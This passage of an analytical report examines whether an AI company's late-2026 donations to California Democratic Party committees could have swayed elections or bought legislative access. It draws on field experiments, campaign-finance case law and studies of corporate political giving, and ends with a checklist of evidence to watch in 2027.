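Opposition to Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, is another possible motive, but it is unlikely to be the main one. Anthropic's founders are billionaires, and some wealthy Californians made political donations in 2026 to fight the tax. But the state party supported it, so anyone who mainly wanted to defeat it would hardly have sent that party $525,000.

More evidence could still change this ranking. Some of it will become public in the reports due early in 2027.

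| Possible reason | Evidence that would make it more likely |
| --- | --- |
| AI law | Gifts from Anthropic to members of the committees that handle AI bills, or a sharp rise in its state lobbying once the new session begins |
| State business | A decision to buy or extend Claude close to the date of the gift, or a request for money from an official involved in one |
| Counterweight to rivals | Party spending in the last days of the campaign against candidates whom Meta or Google supported |
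| Goodwill | Similar sums from unrelated companies to the same county parties in the same week |
| Opposition to Trump | Turnout work by the $150,000 group in contested congressional districts, or company gifts to Democratic parties in other states |

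## Estimating the effect on the election

Anthropic's $900,000 almost certainly didn't change any statewide result in November 2026. It could have changed the winner of a legislative race only if that race was extremely close. Dividing the money by the cost of winning one extra vote gives a rough estimate of the votes it added, which can be compared with the margins.

### What was on the ballot

Proposition 39, the measure that the California Democratic Party spent the most to defeat, would have amended the state constitution to require voters to show government-issued identification at polling places or, if voting by mail, to write the last four digits of an identification number on their ballots. It would also have required election officials to verify voters' citizenship.

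Carl DeMaio, a Republican assemblymember from San Diego, put the voter ID measure on the ballot with his political group, Reform California. Republicans across the country gave $37 million to support it, according to *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal* (Lathan, 2026). Supporters said it would deter fraud and pointed out that 36 other states require or request some identification. Democratic leaders called it voter suppression, and experts broadly agree that voter fraud is rare in California.

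The Associated Press declared Proposition 39 defeated on election night. With 49% of the votes counted, about 60% were against it. The ACLU of Northern California's *California Voters Reject MAGA-backed Proposition 39* (2026) presented the result as a message to Donald Trump. The ACLU had a reason to describe the vote that way because it opposed the measure, but Democrats did well almost everywhere in California that day.

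| Contest | Result | Margin in votes | Margin in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governor | Xavier Becerra (D) 65.7%, Steve Hilton (R) 34.3% | 4,172,446 | 31.3 |
| Proposition 39 | No about 60%, Yes about 40% (49% counted) | About 2.6 million if the split held | About 20 |
| Senate District 6, Sacramento suburbs | Roger Niello (R) 50.6%, Sean Frame (D) 49.4% | 4,521 | 1.1 |
| Senate District 4, Sierra Nevada and Central Valley | Alexandra Duarte (R) 51.8%, Jaron Brandon (D) 48.2% | 13,554 | 3.6 |
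| Senate District 16, southern Central Valley | Melissa Hurtado (D) 62.8%, Guillermo Gonzalez (R) 37.2% | 49,821 | 25.5 |

The Proposition 39 margin is based on an assumed total of about 13 million votes, roughly as many as were cast for governor. The other figures could still change slightly because the secretary of state has until December 11 to certify the results (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026).

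Early counts can be misleading in a close race. Two days after the election, *Three Sacramento-area California Legislature seats locked in close partisan races* (Leathley, 2026) reported that Niello led Frame by 52% to 48%, and Niello's consultant put the lead at about 9,000 votes. Ballots counted later cut that lead in half.

Democrats also took two State Senate seats from Republicans, District 36 and District 40, and now hold 32 of the 40 seats. They gained eight seats in the Assembly and hold 68 of 80, which beats the party's previous record of 62. Before the election, they already had more than the 27 senators and 54 assemblymembers needed for a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Even if Anthropic's money had won them a seat or two, it would not have changed who controls the Legislature.

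### What the turnout experiments found

Political scientists have run hundreds of randomized trials of get-out-the-vote work. They randomly choose some people from a list of registered voters to receive a visit, a call, a text or a letter. The rest, the control group, get nothing. After the election they look up who voted, which is public record in the United States, though how each person voted is secret. Because the groups were chosen at random, a larger difference in turnout between them than chance would produce is evidence that the contact worked.

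Canvassers never reach everyone on their list, so researchers adjust for that. Suppose a group tries to visit 10,000 people and talks to 3,000 of them. If 52% of the 10,000 vote, compared with 50% of the control group, the visits produced 200 extra votes:

200 extra votes ÷ 3,000 conversations = 1 vote for every 15 conversations

Alan Gerber and Donald Green started the modern version of this research with *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000). Their trial covered about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. In-person visits raised turnout by almost nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached, and each piece of mail raised turnout by about half a point. Phone calls from a commercial call center had no detectable effect.

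Later trials, many of them combined in Green and Gerber's handbook *Get Out the Vote* (2015), mostly found smaller effects for visits and somewhat better results for calls. Texting results depend heavily on who gets the message. Allison Dale and Aaron Strauss found in *Don't Forget to Vote* (2009) that text reminders raised turnout by three points among people who had recently registered and given their phone numbers. In *Text Messages as Mobilization Tools* (2011), Neil Malhotra and colleagues found an effect of less than one point for unsolicited texts in San Mateo County, one of the five counties where Anthropic gave to the local party.

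| Method | Rough number of people needed for one extra vote |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation at the door | 15 |
| Phone conversation with a volunteer | 35 to 40 |
| Phone conversation with a paid caller | Over 100 |
| Text message | 33 if the person gave their number, over 100 if not |
| Ordinary mail | 200 or more |

Some mail works much better. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer sent Michigan households a letter that showed whether they and their neighbors had voted in past elections and promised an updated list after the next one. Turnout rose by about eight percentage points. Campaigns rarely copy the letter in full because it makes many people angry.

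These experiments usually measure the effect of one extra contact, not of a whole campaign. Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler, in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* (2018), estimated that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by seven or eight percentage points in the states they targeted most heavily. But those campaigns spent far more than $900,000, over many months.

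### Changing people's minds

Persuading people to switch sides is harder than getting supporters to vote, at least when the ballot shows party labels. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

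They found exceptions. Contact long before an election could change opinions, but the change faded before people voted. Contact could also persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify people who might switch. Persuasion was more effective in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply choose their party's candidate. Party money spent against Proposition 39 was therefore more likely to change minds than money spent on a race between a Democrat and a Republican. But the measure lost by about 20 points, so it would have failed without that money.

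Some researchers would dispute an estimate of zero for television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. They found that advertising won votes, mainly by persuasion, and mattered much more in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. The study did not include state legislative races, but advertising could plausibly matter there too, because many voters know little about the candidates.

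### Dividing the money by the cost of a vote

Green and Gerber's handbook puts the cost of an extra vote from canvassing at a little over $30, or about $45 in 2026 dollars. This is a good low estimate of the cost per vote, because few other methods are as cheap.

Research on campaign spending in general can provide a high estimate. Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994) compared races in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once, to separate the effect of money from the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. It found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, won a candidate at most about a third of one percent of the vote.

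That sum is worth about $250,000 today. In a race with 170,000 voters, a third of one percent is about 560 votes, so each vote cost about $450. The real cost could be higher, because Levitt's figure is an upper limit on the share of the vote the money could win.

| Money | Extra votes at $45 each | Extra votes at $450 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150,000 for the turnout group | 3,333 | 333 |
| $274,000, the most that the gifts to party committees could have added to state candidates' funds | 6,089 | 609 |
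| The whole $900,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The last row is hypothetical. Federal law kept the party from spending most of its share on turnout work, and some of the money may have paid for rent or stayed in the bank.

Even 20,000 votes would have been less than 0.5% of Becerra's margin and less than 1% of the margin on Proposition 39. Anthropic would have needed to give about 209 times as much to match Becerra's margin, even at the low estimate of cost per vote.

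The legislative races are a better place to look for an effect. At the low cost per vote, giving all $274,000 to Frame would have added more votes than the 4,521 he lost by. At the high cost, it would have added about an eighth of that number. If he did receive any of this money, it wasn't enough for him to win. The gift could have changed the outcome only in a race that a Democrat won by fewer votes than the money added.

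In 2022, the San Francisco Democratic Party gave Melissa Hurtado's campaign $250,000, and she won by about 20 votes. At $450 a vote, that money would have added about 550 votes, so it may well have decided the seat. But $9,000 would have added about 20 votes at the same rate, so anyone who gave her that much could also claim to have decided it.

#### The odds before the election

Donors in late October don't know which races will be that close. Suppose a party sends the whole $274,000 to one candidate in a race that polls show as tied, and the final margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between a 20,000-vote loss and a 20,000-vote win. At the low cost per vote, the money has about a 15% chance of changing the winner:

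6,089 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 15%

At the high estimate of the cost per vote, the chance of changing the result is about 1.5%. Spreading the same money across ten such races would gain each candidate a tenth as many votes, so the chance of changing at least one result would be about the same.

#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats each extra vote as a vote for a Democrat, which is nearly right if a turnout group contacts only committed Democrats. If the group contacted people regardless of party, and they split as the state did in the race for governor, many of the extra votes would go to Republicans. The 3,333 extra votes at the low cost would then improve the Democratic margin by only about 1,040.

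Persuading a voter to switch sides changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate gains a vote and the other loses one. If money won votes this way, the high-cost figures would double when compared with the margins, and the $274,000 would have about a 3% chance of changing the winner in the tied race.

The estimate also assumes that the last dollar spent has as much effect as the first. When both parties have already spent millions on a race, many voters have heard from the campaigns repeatedly, so another call has less effect. Anthropic's whole gift was less than 1% of the $128 million in spending on legislative races that Johnson and Kimelman counted.

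### Money that arrives four days before the vote

Anthropic's money came too late to win the votes of the many Californians who had already mailed their ballots. A county party can't recruit and train a large canvassing team over a weekend, and a letter printed on Friday might not arrive before Tuesday. These limits push the cost per vote above $45.

Late money has some advantages, however. California counties tell campaigns which voters have returned their ballots, so a campaign can stop contacting those people and concentrate on the rest. The effect of late advertising also has less time to fade before election day. In 2006, Gerber and colleagues worked with a campaign for governor of Texas to vary the timing and amount of about $2 million in television and radio advertising. They found that the television ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon disappeared (*How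 Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). So a party that could still buy advertising on October 30 would not necessarily have wasted its money.

A gift can also pay for spending that came before it. If Anthropic had promised the money in September, the state party could have spent more that month, before most people had voted, and used the gift to pay the bills. There is no evidence of such a promise, but campaigns often spend money they expect to receive. The party's February report will show what it still owed on October 17 and how quickly it paid those debts.

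The party might also have spent the same amount without Anthropic, by drawing on its savings or asking another donor. In that case the gift had no effect on the 2026 election, but it left the party with more money for later elections or saved another donor money.

### Why wins and losses say little about the money

AI companies and their investors put far larger sums into other races in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the super PAC network that supports lighter AI regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year. That is about 139 times Anthropic's October donation in California.

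The best-known fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported in February that Jobs and Democracy, one of the super PACs affiliated with Public First Action, was spending $450,000 to help him. By then his opponents in the AI industry had spent $1.1 million attacking him. Both sides eventually spent millions, and Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

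The result alone doesn't establish the Washington Examiner's claim that the spending against Bores helped Lasher win. The spending may have helped, particularly since persuasion works better in a primary, but Lasher had the support of much of the local party establishment and might have won anyway. If the attacks lowered Bores's share of the vote by three points and the spending on his side raised it by three, the result would be the same as if nobody had spent anything. The attacks may even have helped Bores a little by making him better known.

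Zhou reported that Public First Action put $3 million toward Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress in San Francisco. That was more than three times Anthropic's California gift, and it went to a single House race. But a win for Wiener would not show that the money worked, because he had represented the city in the State Senate since 2016 and voters knew him long before the AI money arrived.

In *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test*, Wolffe (2026) treated the November races as a test of big spending in contests between Democrats. Counting wins is a poor way to judge that spending, because a group can improve its record by supporting candidates who are already ahead, and many of the technology industry's winners ran in safe Democratic districts. A group that takes on difficult races will lose more often, even if its spending gains more votes.

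Money also tends to go to races where a candidate is in trouble. Gary Jacobson, in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978), found that the more incumbents spent, the worse they did. Incumbents raise and spend the most when they face a strong challenger, and those are the races they are most likely to lose, so the spending itself probably didn't drive voters away.

In 2026, supporters of Proposition 39 lost by a wide margin after raising $37 million. A dozen Anthropic employees gave Becerra about $470,000 before the primary, and he won in November by more than four million votes. These results don't show that the $37 million had no effect or that the $470,000 made Becerra governor.

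Measuring the effect properly would require comparing voters who saw the campaign with similar voters who didn't. A super PAC could do this by randomly choosing which neighborhoods get its mail and comparing the results by precinct. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton used this method in Oregon and found that an advocacy group's mailed voter guide changed how people voted on ballot measures (*Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, 2015). Campaigns have little reason to publish such tests, because a good result would help their rivals and a bad one would discourage their donors.

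## Judging whether such a gift buys access or policy

A political gift that changes no election can still benefit the donor if officials treat the donor better afterward. They might agree to a meeting they would otherwise have refused, or change a vote or the wording of a bill. They might also have promised to do so in return for the money, which is a crime. Someone who accuses Anthropic of buying influence in Sacramento could mean any of these, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

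To show that gifts buy meetings, a critic has to compare donors with similar people whom officials don't know to be donors. Showing that a gift changed a law is much harder, because the critic needs a good estimate of what officials would have done without the money. Neither claim requires a secret deal, since officials may favor a donor without anyone asking them to. Bribery does require a corrupt offer, demand or agreement, but it doesn't require any effect on policy, so a legislator who sells a vote she would have cast anyway has still taken a bribe.

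### Where a contribution becomes a bribe

The Supreme Court upheld limits on political contributions in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) because donors might use large gifts to obtain favors in return (a quid pro quo). *The appearance and the reality of quid pro quo corruption* (Robertson, Winkelman and colleagues, 2016) explains that the Court now considers campaign finance rules unconstitutional unless they target such exchanges or the appearance of them.

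Criminal law makes a similar distinction. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), a West Virginia legislator had taken money from foreign-trained doctors who wanted a law that would let them keep practicing. The Court held that a campaign contribution counts as extortion under federal law only if the official takes it in return for an explicit promise to do or not do something official. Legislators constantly raise money from people whose interests they support, and a looser rule would make much of that fundraising a crime. The promise doesn't have to be in writing, and courts have generally let juries infer it from what the two sides said and did.

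Two later rulings narrowed federal law further. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), a Virginia governor and his wife had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman. The Court held that an "official act" means a decision or action on a specific matter, such as a bill or a contract, and that arranging a meeting is not enough by itself. A donor who pays only for a meeting has probably not committed federal bribery, even if the payment is objectionable. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Court held that the main federal law on bribing state and local officials doesn't cover a reward for a past act if nobody agreed to the reward beforehand. That law would not apply if Anthropic had simply given the $900,000 to thank Democrats for bills they had already passed.

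California's Penal Code makes it a crime to give or offer a legislator anything of value with corrupt intent to influence her official actions. She also commits a crime if she asks for or accepts it on the understanding that it will influence her.

A corrupt agreement is still illegal if the money goes through another organization. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates put about $60 million into a nonprofit secretly controlled by Larry Householder, a state legislator. He used the money to elect allies who made him speaker, then pushed through a law worth more than $1 billion to two struggling nuclear plants. A federal jury convicted him in 2023, and he received a 20-year sentence. Prosecutors had recordings, messages and testimony from participants in the scheme. No evidence of this kind has emerged about Anthropic's gift, and its size and timing alone could not prove an agreement.

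### Access: an experiment with congressional offices

The best evidence on access is Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In the summer of 2013, they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted House members to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. The group asked 191 congressional offices, all from one party, for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen CREDO members who lived near the district office.

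Everyone who was to attend had given to political campaigns before. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts, then picked one office in each set at random. The group told that office that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the other two that they were "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same, and the group's staff used prepared answers to any questions.

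| Most senior person the group could meet | "Donors" (64 offices) | "Constituents" (127 offices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 5 (7.8%) | 3 (2.4%) |
| Member or chief of staff | 8 (12.5%) | 3 (2.4%) |
| Member or any senior aide | 12 (18.8%) | 7 (5.5%) |
| Anyone at all | 31 (48.4%) | 55 (43.3%) |

The donors were about five times as likely to get a meeting with the member or the chief of staff. If the wording had made no difference, a gap that large would have appeared by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker when only meetings with members are counted, because a gap as large as the one found would have appeared by chance 7% of the time. The donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting of any kind, so the wording mainly affected the rank of the person they met.

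These are small numbers, so "five times" is a rough figure. In ordinary records, donors may meet politicians more often simply because they agree on policy, but because of the random assignment, agreement could not have produced the difference here.

The experiment can't explain why the offices reacted as they did. They may have hoped for money, or they may have assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the bill. It also didn't show that the meetings changed anything. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and some of those nine had never answered the emails.

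The result is also relevant to party gifts because the emails didn't say that the visitors had given to the member they wanted to meet. Kalla and Broockman point out that a politician may court someone who gave to others in the hope of getting that person's next donation, or to keep it from going to her opponent. A California legislator who received none of Anthropic's money could think the same way about the company after it gave $750,000 to her party.

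But unlike CREDO's members, Anthropic was not a stranger asking for a first meeting. Before the gift, it had supported the state's main AI safety law and reached an agreement with the governor on the use of Claude. A company in that position can probably meet most legislators without donating. If 90% of offices would meet it anyway, a gift can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points. Any benefit is more likely to be a quicker reply, a meeting with someone more senior, or a call before a bill changes instead of after.

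The larger effect may be on other people, because meeting with a donor leaves legislators less time for a tenants' group or a small company that would bear the cost of a new AI rule.

### Policy: why companies give so little

If political gifts reliably produced valuable laws, companies should give far more than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle after the 1972 election, when campaigns spent about $200 million, which was tiny compared with the value of the government's decisions.

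In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most campaign money comes from individuals who give as a way of taking part in politics, much as others volunteer, and not as an investment. They also reviewed studies of whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. According to Kalla and Broockman, the review found that more than 75% of this research was inconclusive or pointed the opposite way.

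One weakness in the argument is that companies may give little because a little is enough. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda, 2004) reports that the sugar industry gave members of Congress $1.3 million in 2001 and 2002, while a farm bill contained $1 billion in price supports for it. If the gifts produced the supports, each dollar returned about $770. But sugar growers also have votes, lobbyists and longtime allies in farm states, and the supports might have passed without the gifts.

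#### Company money for parties

The 2004 study is especially useful because it covers company gifts to parties. Before McCain–Feingold, companies could give national parties unlimited "soft money", officially for party building. On December 10, 2003, the Supreme Court upheld the law's ban on such gifts 5–4. Investors had little idea which way the Court would rule. If soft money had been buying very profitable favors, the companies that gave the most should have lost roughly 1% to 5% of their value that day.

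Large companies that had given at least $1 million in soft money lost 0.1%, while those that had given little or none lost 0.8%. The whole market fell by about 0.5%. The researchers, who described themselves as "good liberal Democrats", had expected to find that companies profited from their gifts. They concluded that the usual story of very high returns was "almost surely wrong".

That conclusion is a little strong. Investors may have expected the companies to find other ways to give, as donors in California did after Proposition 34. Share prices also move every day for many reasons, so this method can detect a large loss but not a small one.

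#### When a company's candidate narrowly wins

In *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose political action committees had supported only the winner of a close election with companies whose committees had supported only the loser. Luck largely decides who wins such a race, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If politicians repay donors, the companies that backed winners should gain value after the election.

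Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes a study of 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010, including races for governor and state legislatures. When a candidate won narrowly, the share price of a company that had donated to them rose by an average of 0.05%, which could easily have been chance. The researchers also followed betting odds in 119 Senate races and found no clear connection between a candidate's chances and the donor's share price.

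In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they could rule out an average gain above 0.3% of a company's value. That limit helps in judging whether companies run the country, but it is too loose to show whether a gift is worth its price. The median company in the data gave only $3,750 in an election cycle and was worth about $1 billion, so a 0.3% gain would have been $3 million. At Anthropic's target valuation of $1.3 trillion, the same percentage would be $3.9 billion. The $900,000 would pay for itself with a gain of about 0.00007%, which no study of share prices could detect. The research is good evidence that an ordinary contribution doesn't transform a company's fortunes, but it can't establish that Anthropic's gift was a waste of money.

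Other researchers have found larger effects. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, studied close special elections to Congress, which are held outside the regular calendar. Companies that had backed the winners outperformed those that had backed the losers by 1.7% to 6.8% of their value. Special elections are rare, so the sample was small, and small samples often produce extreme results. The much larger study therefore deserves more weight on the average effect.

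Influence may be easiest to find in government contracts. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) used close elections in a similar way and found that politically connected companies won more and larger federal contracts, with less competition and looser oversight. Later state purchases of Claude are therefore worth watching.

### Evidence from the states

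State politics might be easier to influence than Congress because fewer journalists cover it and many decisions affect a single industry, but the research is divided.

*Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?* (2021), by Alexander Fouirnaies and Anthony Fowler, examines how insurers fared when states changed their rules on company contributions. States regulate insurers closely, and insurers give heavily to state politicians. If gifts buy favors, insurers should do worse after a state restricts them, but Fouirnaies and Fowler found little evidence of this across several measures of the industry's performance. The study is probably the closest match to Anthropic's case, since it concerns company contributions at state level. However, it would also find little effect if donors could get around the restrictions.

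In *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, Jingshu Wen found a different pattern among health insurers. Those that gave more to state officials received higher payments under the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid in states where news coverage suggested that corruption was already common. If this is right, a national average may hide favors in a few states. But a company that expects to do more business with a state also has more reason to give there, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the gifts caused the higher payments.

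The clearest finding of influence on policy concerns companies' independent expenditures rather than their donations. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision struck down bans on such spending, which about half the states had. Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines, in *Campaign finance regulations and public policy* (2021), used the other states to estimate what would have happened in these states without the ruling. The states that lost their bans adopted policies friendlier to companies on issues that affect business broadly. Policies that matter little to companies didn't shift, which makes a general move to the right a less likely explanation.

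California had no such ban, so the ruling did not change its rules in this way. The result is also more relevant to the independent expenditures that Google and Meta funded in 2026 than to Anthropic's gift to a party.

### Why a gift to a party is different

Most of this research follows money from a company to one politician, but Anthropic's $750,000 went to party committees. Split equally among the 100 Democrats who now sit in the 120-seat Legislature, it would come to $7,500 each. Nobody would divide it that way, but the figure helps explain why a particular member might feel no debt to Anthropic. If the party helped her campaign, she would be grateful to the party. The party's officers know about the gift, but they don't vote on bills. The party would also have kept its majority without the money.

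Legislative leaders, however, can influence where party money goes, as the Sacramento committee's treasurer described in 2004. They also choose committee chairs and can decide whether a bill gets a hearing, so one leader's gratitude could help a company more than that of 20 other members. Donors seem to understand the value of such posts. *When are agenda setters valuable* cites several earlier studies in which committee seats, majority status and leadership positions affected who received contributions.

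A leader who personally asked for the gift would know who gave it. In a state that one party dominates, the same small group is also likely to be in charge next year, so a donor doesn't have to rebuild the relationship after each election.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on who asked Anthropic for the money. If a party employee solicited it as one of many gifts in the last week of the campaign, it probably bought a little goodwill and an invitation to the next fundraiser. If a legislative leader asked for it and chose which county parties received it, the company may have gained real access to someone who controls the agenda. Even that access would not prove that the donation changed a law.

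### What to look for in 2027

Anthropic will probably get some of what it wants in 2027, whether or not the gift had any effect. If legislators take up as many AI bills as they did last session, some will turn out well for any company. They also passed SB 53 a year before the gift, so another vote for AI safety rules would mostly show that they hadn't changed their minds.

Other political spending also makes it hard to tell how the gift affected the legislative session. Wolffe (2026), in *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's legislature*, reported that almost all the candidates backed by the new technology-funded groups won. If the Legislature weakens AI rules, the new members are a more obvious explanation than a gift to the party. Anthropic employees also gave to Becerra, the incoming governor. If he signs a bill the company likes, it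 would be hard to separate the effect of their gifts from that of the company's own.

The most useful bills will be those on which Anthropic and other large AI companies take opposite sides, because general support for the industry can't explain the result. A fair test would compare how often Anthropic got its way before and after October 2026, then make the same comparison for a similar company that gave the party nothing. It should count every bill on which either company took a public position. Anyone planning such a test should list the bills before the votes, since it is easy to find influence afterward by choosing the right examples.

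Even a careful count is weak evidence on its own. If Anthropic takes a position on ten bills and would normally win half, it would still win seven or more by luck about 17% of the time.

If the February reports show that the county parties passed money to particular incumbents, a researcher could also check whether those legislators changed their votes on AI more than similar Democrats who received none.

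Influence can also mean stopping a bill. The appropriations committees place many bills that would cost the state money on a "suspense file." They decide hundreds of these bills at a time, in hearings usually held in May and August, often without explaining why a bill advances or dies. A favor to a donor would be easier to hide there than in a recorded vote.

Meetings are the hardest part to check, because California doesn't make legislators publish their calendars. Lobbying reports come out every quarter, with the first for 2027 due at the end of April, but they don't list every conversation.

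| What to check | Would count for influence | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bills that divide the AI companies | Democratic leaders switch to Anthropic's side after opposing similar bills before | Leaders vote as they did before, or Anthropic loses |
| Amendments | A late change helps Anthropic in particular, and its usual allies object | The change helps all developers, or other groups had long asked for it |
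| Suspense file | Bills that Anthropic opposed die while similar bills with similar costs advance | Its opposition makes no visible difference |
| Meetings | Leaders who raised party money see Anthropic more often than comparable companies that didn't give | Those companies, and Anthropic's critics, get the same access |
| Lobbying reports | Anthropic wins more often without lobbying more | Its lobbying rises sharply, which could explain any success |
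| Further gifts | Money arrives at a leader's request while a bill Anthropic cares about is pending | Gifts follow the election calendar and continue after defeats |
| State purchases of Claude | An agency avoids competitive bidding after a party leader steps in | Anthropic competes for the contract on ordinary terms |
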